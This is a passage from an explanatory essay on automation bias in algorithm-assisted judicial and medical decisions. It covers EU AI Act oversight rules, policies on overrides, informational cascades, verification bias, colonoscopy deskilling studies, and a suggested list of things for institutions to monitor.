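A tool could also point out important facts and leave the decision to the human. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that picks a few facts from a long file, choosing different ones for each case. For the 21-year-old arrested for theft, it might highlight the pending charge and the missed court date instead of reporting a score of 5. A judge who hears that he was in hospital on the court date knows which fact to discount. She can also see that the missed date is already in her file, which makes her less likely to count it twice.

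Guo and Spiess distinguish between naive readers, who accept the highlighted facts as given and guess the rest, and sophisticated readers, who also consider why the algorithm chose those facts. A sophisticated reader might conclude, for example, that the rest of the file is unremarkable. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, because a system designed for sophisticated readers can fail badly with others, and the best version of it is often infeasible to compute. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, because additional facts can mislead a naive reader.

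No people took part in the simulation, so it can't show whether judges would use highlighted facts well. Highlighting could also bring back an implied recommendation. If the algorithm picked out three damaging facts and nothing favourable, a judge might feel she was releasing the defendant against advice. Highlights can also draw attention away from whatever the software missed, as Alberdi and colleagues warned about marks on images.

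### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard or override the output in any particular case.

The human oversight requirement is not yet in force. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary of the proposed amendments, lists it among the obligations whose dates would change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the adopted amendments delay the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include some AI systems that assist courts. For products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such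 as medical devices, the rules start in August 2028. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the exact dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. It also softens a related duty on organisations that provide or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

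Awareness is a limited remedy, since warning Skitka's students about automation errors reduced only one of the two kinds. Being free to override doesn't guarantee good overrides either. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate. A doctor who follows the software because she fears a lawsuit may already know that she is over-relying on it. Article 14 lets her disagree but doesn't change the legal risk of doing so.

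### Protecting overrides or limiting them

Institutions can make overrides easier, such as by shielding careful decisions from blame, or harder, such as by requiring a supervisor's approval. Which is better depends on who is overriding. In the mid-Atlantic figures, deferring to the tool yields a 3.5-point gain for the weaker judges and a 1.5-point loss for the stronger ones. With equal caseloads, making everyone defer would therefore reduce misconduct unless more than 70% of judges belonged to the stronger group. Only about 10% of the mid-Atlantic judges did better than the tool.

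If every judge deferred to the algorithm, courts would still lose what the more skilled judges know. A court could instead give judges with good records more freedom to depart from its recommendations, since the mid-Atlantic judges' skill was fairly stable over time. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can estimate V separately for different decision-makers, which would let a hospital choose which cases to automate and which to hand over for each doctor. Courts would find this harder to defend, because a defendant's chance of release would depend on whether his judge's record was good enough for the judge to be allowed to disagree with the algorithm.

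Another option is to limit overrides by reason instead of by person. A judge could freely depart from the recommendation if she named a relevant fact that the tool lacked, such as a hospital stay. Otherwise, she would need approval. This would rule out harsher decisions prompted by a stranger's crime, at least when judges recognised that the crime had influenced them. But the Douglas County transcripts suggest that people could easily satisfy such a rule. Workers there nearly always found a reason why a surprising score was wrong, and they sometimes misunderstood which facts the tool used.

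A court that limits overrides could still ask judges to record what they would have decided. The court would then follow the tool in most cases and still keep evidence that might show where the tool fails. Judges would have to report honestly, however, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate their views if they know a system will combine them with its own assessment.

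## What to watch after a tool is in use

Other people rely on the decisions of judges and doctors. A colleague treats a doctor's diagnosis as a second opinion, the hospital records it as the correct answer, and a developer may train the next version of the tool on it. All of them are misled if the doctor only repeated the tool's recommendation. Judges' and doctors' reliance on a tool, and their own skill, can also change over months of use, so even a careful trial at launch doesn't establish how the tool will affect later decisions.

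### Three opinions that count as one

Suppose three radiologists are each right on 70% of difficult scans, the tool is right on 80%, and all four err independently. A radiologist who knows only her own reading and the tool's does best to follow the tool whenever the two readings conflict. If all three do this, none is over-relying on the tool, but the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as the tool alone.

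The panel could do better by recording its three readings before anyone sees the tool's answer, and then pooling all four. In odds, a radiologist's reading counts for 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the tool's for 0.8/0.2, or 4. A two-to-one vote against the tool leaves a net 2.3, which is too weak to outweigh it, but three readings against it multiply to about 12.7. The best rule is therefore to follow the tool unless all three radiologists disagree with it:

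0.8 × (1 − 0.3³) + 0.2 × 0.7³ = 0.778 + 0.069 = 0.847, or 84.7%

The first term covers scans where the tool is right and at least one radiologist agrees, and the second covers scans where the tool is wrong and all three radiologists are right. In 1,000 scans, the unanimous panel corrects 69 of the tool's errors and overturns 22 of its correct answers.

Copying also makes agreement misleading. Four matching readings are right 98% of the time if they were made independently, but only 80% of the time if three of them came from radiologists who copied the tool. A patient who gets a third opinion can't tell which happened.

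### Cascades that start with the tool

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how a line of sensible people can stop learning from each other. Each person sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. If the first two doctors diagnose pneumonia, a third reasonably agrees even if her own evidence points elsewhere, because she is outnumbered. Other doctors then can't infer her evidence from her diagnosis, so the fourth is in the same position as she was. This informational cascade continues even if the first two doctors were wrong.

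*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a tool whose prediction everyone sees. If the tool is at least as accurate as one person's own evidence, even the first person follows it, and nobody's private evidence enters the record. If it is less accurate, the first few people still act on their own evidence and may correct its errors. The table applies the paper's formulas to a long line of people who would each be right 70% of the time alone.

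| Tool's accuracy | Consensus is right when the tool is right | Consensus is right when the tool is wrong | Consensus is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 62% | 78% |
| 69% | 89% | 62% | 80% |
| 71% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Improving the tool's accuracy from 69% to 71% makes the consensus worse because people stop contributing what they know. With these numbers, a tool has to be right about 84.5% of the time before simply following it works better than treating it as one more piece of weak evidence.

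Real people defer less than the model predicts. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 480 groups of 11 people judged, one after another, whether news stories were true. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's first impressions about 51.5%, so everyone should have copied the AI from the start. The average participant instead gave the AI about half as much weight as their own impression, but as much as the judgments of three or four earlier participants. About a fifth gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. Doctors have better private information than people judging news stories, so these weights may not apply in a clinic.

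*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) reports the same loss in experiments. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike and reduced their "unique human knowledge", which is what people know that the AI does not. In simulations based on those experiments, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice. Lu and colleagues simulated one version of this, giving each person a separate prediction, which raised the accuracy of a mixed crowd's consensus from 85% to 99%. But their simulation assumes that the errors in these predictions are independent, which is unlikely if the models learned from similar data.

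Keeping human judgments separate from the tool is more practical. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides only if they disagree. For the radiologists above, this method would be right 82.6% of the time and would need a second reading for 38% of scans. The paper reports accuracy up to 10 percentage points higher than a majority vote among people, at 28% to 44% lower cost. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes similar gains from simulated groups, based on more than 40,000 diagnoses. When the AI models failed, human diagnosticians often knew the answer. Those gains would shrink if the doctors had seen the AI's answer first.

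### Testing and retraining on deferential decisions

A hospital may check a tool by comparing its answers with doctors' final diagnoses. If the doctors saw the tool's answers first, the hospital is partly comparing the tool with itself. The indiscriminate reader in the earlier example matched the tool in 956 of 1,000 cases, although the tool was right in only 900. The tool would appear 95.6% accurate instead of 90% if the hospital judged it against her decisions.

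When a tool is retrained on decisions by people who over-relied on it, the new version learns the old one's mistakes. The table compares the errors in two sets of diagnoses by the same reader.

| Per 1,000 cases | Decided without the tool | Decided with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 150 | 110 |
| Wrong diagnoses that repeat the tool's error | 15 | 83 |

The diagnoses made with the tool contain fewer errors, but they aren't necessarily better data for training a new model. A model trained on many similar cases can average out scattered errors, but not an error that appears in 83 of every 100 cases the old tool got wrong. If the tool mistakes surgical scars for tumours and radiologists go along with it, the scars will be recorded as tumours in the training data.

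A tool can influence even outcomes recorded later. The child-welfare score in Douglas County predicts whether a child will be removed from home. It rarely changed decisions there, but in a county where high scores led to more investigations, and those led to more removals, the predictions would come true partly because staff had acted on them.

### A supervisor who never finds out

Even a doctor who watches outcomes closely may never learn whether the tool is better than she is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a doctor who sees a machine's recommendation and decides, case after case, whether to order a biopsy. She wants to make the right decision for each patient, but she finds out whether the machine was right, and updates her opinion of it, only when she orders the biopsy. They call this verification bias.

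Suppose a doctor isn't sure which of two kinds of machine she has. The better kind flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy patients, and the worse kind flags 70% of cancers and 20% of healthy patients. Each time a flagged patient turns out to have cancer, the odds that she has the better machine are multiplied by about 1.3 (0.9/0.7). Each false alarm halves those odds (0.1/0.2).

If 10% of patients have cancer, the better machine flags 90 people with cancer and 90 healthy people in every 1,000 patients. A doctor who trusts it biopsies all 180 and finds cancer in half. After ten flags, five of them right, the odds that she has the better machine have fallen by a factor of nine. She doesn't count the 810 healthy people it correctly cleared in the machine's favor, because nobody biopsied them.

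As her trust falls, she goes back to ordering biopsies on her own suspicions, including for patients the machine cleared. Many of those biopsies find nothing, which shows that the machine was right, so her trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief never settles if the disease is rare enough (below about 23% of patients with these numbers). If the disease is common enough (above about 44%), she may instead become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is, even when it is worse.

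According to ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, people who keep overruling a good machine don't necessarily dislike algorithms. Their setting may prevent them from learning how good it is. A bail judge has the reverse problem, since she sees outcomes only for the people she releases. In both settings, the institution has to fix the problem, which it can do by following up on some of the cases that the decision-maker never sees again.

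### Detection skill when the AI is off

If doctors lose skill through disuse, they have less private information, and asking for their independent judgment later won't restore the skill. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps during the examination. The standard measure of a colonoscopy's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

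Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction and the three months after.

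| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point drop between the first two rows could plausibly be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5. The third row shows how a trial of these tools could mislead. A trial run only in the second period would show a gain of about 3 points with the AI, even though detection with the AI was no better than before its introduction.

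The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex.

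Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility because the two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggested seasonal variation as another possible explanation and found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

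A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
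|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods once the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics. But the experienced group's results are compatible with a fall of roughly 5 points. The inexperienced group was gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of its members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

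Both studies may be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital that uses AI every day and depends on its doctors when the system fails. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI performed better later, but the study had only six participants.

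### How the effect changes with exposure

Reliance on a tool can grow or shrink over time. A doctor whose tool is usually right may stop checking it, while judges in Kentucky and Virginia gradually used their tools less. Most trials can't detect such changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure to the algorithm.

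They define four effects. As an invented example, suppose a hospital measures four groups of doctors in the same month, six months into a trial.

| Doctors | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 80% |
| Get it for the first time this month | 88% |
| Have had it since the start | 84% |
| Had it until now and have just lost it | 77% |

The global effect, which compares doctors who have always had the tool with those who never have, is +4 points here. It is the sum of an immediate effect (+8 points for first-time users) and a habituation effect (−4 points after long exposure). The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the tool with those who never had it. Here it is −3 points, which would indicate a loss of skill.

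Readers of a trial that reported only the global effect would see a modest success and miss that this tool had lost half its benefit. Doctors may have started accepting bad advice or ignoring good advice, and the habituation effect doesn't show which. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out. A hospital could also check whether doctors have become more likely to follow the tool when it is wrong.

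A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial would estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns some people to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. Every comparison is between people working in the same period, so an event like the Polish screening suspension would affect both groups being compared.

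Raji and Liu objected that a trial like Dane County's, which shows the tool in only some of each decision-maker's cases, can give a wrong estimate of its effect on decisions. Wang and Baiocchi show that the estimate of how much decisions improve can also be wrong. In one of their models, people agree with the tool more often the more they have seen it. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, constant exposure raises agreement by 20 points, and the trial shows the tool in half of all cases. The trial then understates the tool's long-run benefit by 8 points. More deference helps in this model only because the model assumes that people are no more likely to override wrong advice than right advice. Where people do override wrong advice more often, growing deference could do harm.

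The double wedge needs many decision-makers. In simulations of that model, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only with more than about 175 decision-makers when exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. The mid-Atlantic city had 62 bail judges, fewer than either threshold. Doctors also discuss tools with each other, so a trial may have to assign whole sites instead of individuals.

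### A short monitoring list

A single court or hospital can still collect four kinds of data that would reveal most of these problems.

- **First judgments, logged before the score appears.** A sample of cases is enough. These judgments show how often advice changes a decision, and they give developers labels that the tool's answer in that case hasn't influenced. They may understate what people can do alone, since Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.
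- **Random cases without a score.** The tool should still calculate and store its recommendation for these cases, so that the institution can compare it with the unaided decision. About 1,000 cases a year would measure accuracy near 80% to within 2.5 points either way, enough to notice a large loss of skill. If withholding the score would put patients at risk, the hospital can reveal it after the doctor has committed to a decision and before treatment starts.
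- **Override accuracy for each person.** About 1,000 cases each would reveal a gap as wide as the one between the indiscriminate and selective readers. Smaller differences need years of data. The number of overrides matters too, since fear of blame can leave only the surest ones.
- **Outcomes that don't depend on the decision.** A hospital can use biopsy results and cancer registries, and can have specialists who haven't seen the score re-examine a random sample of patients whom the tool and the doctor both cleared. A court that assigns cases to judges almost at random can instead compare strict judges with lenient ones.
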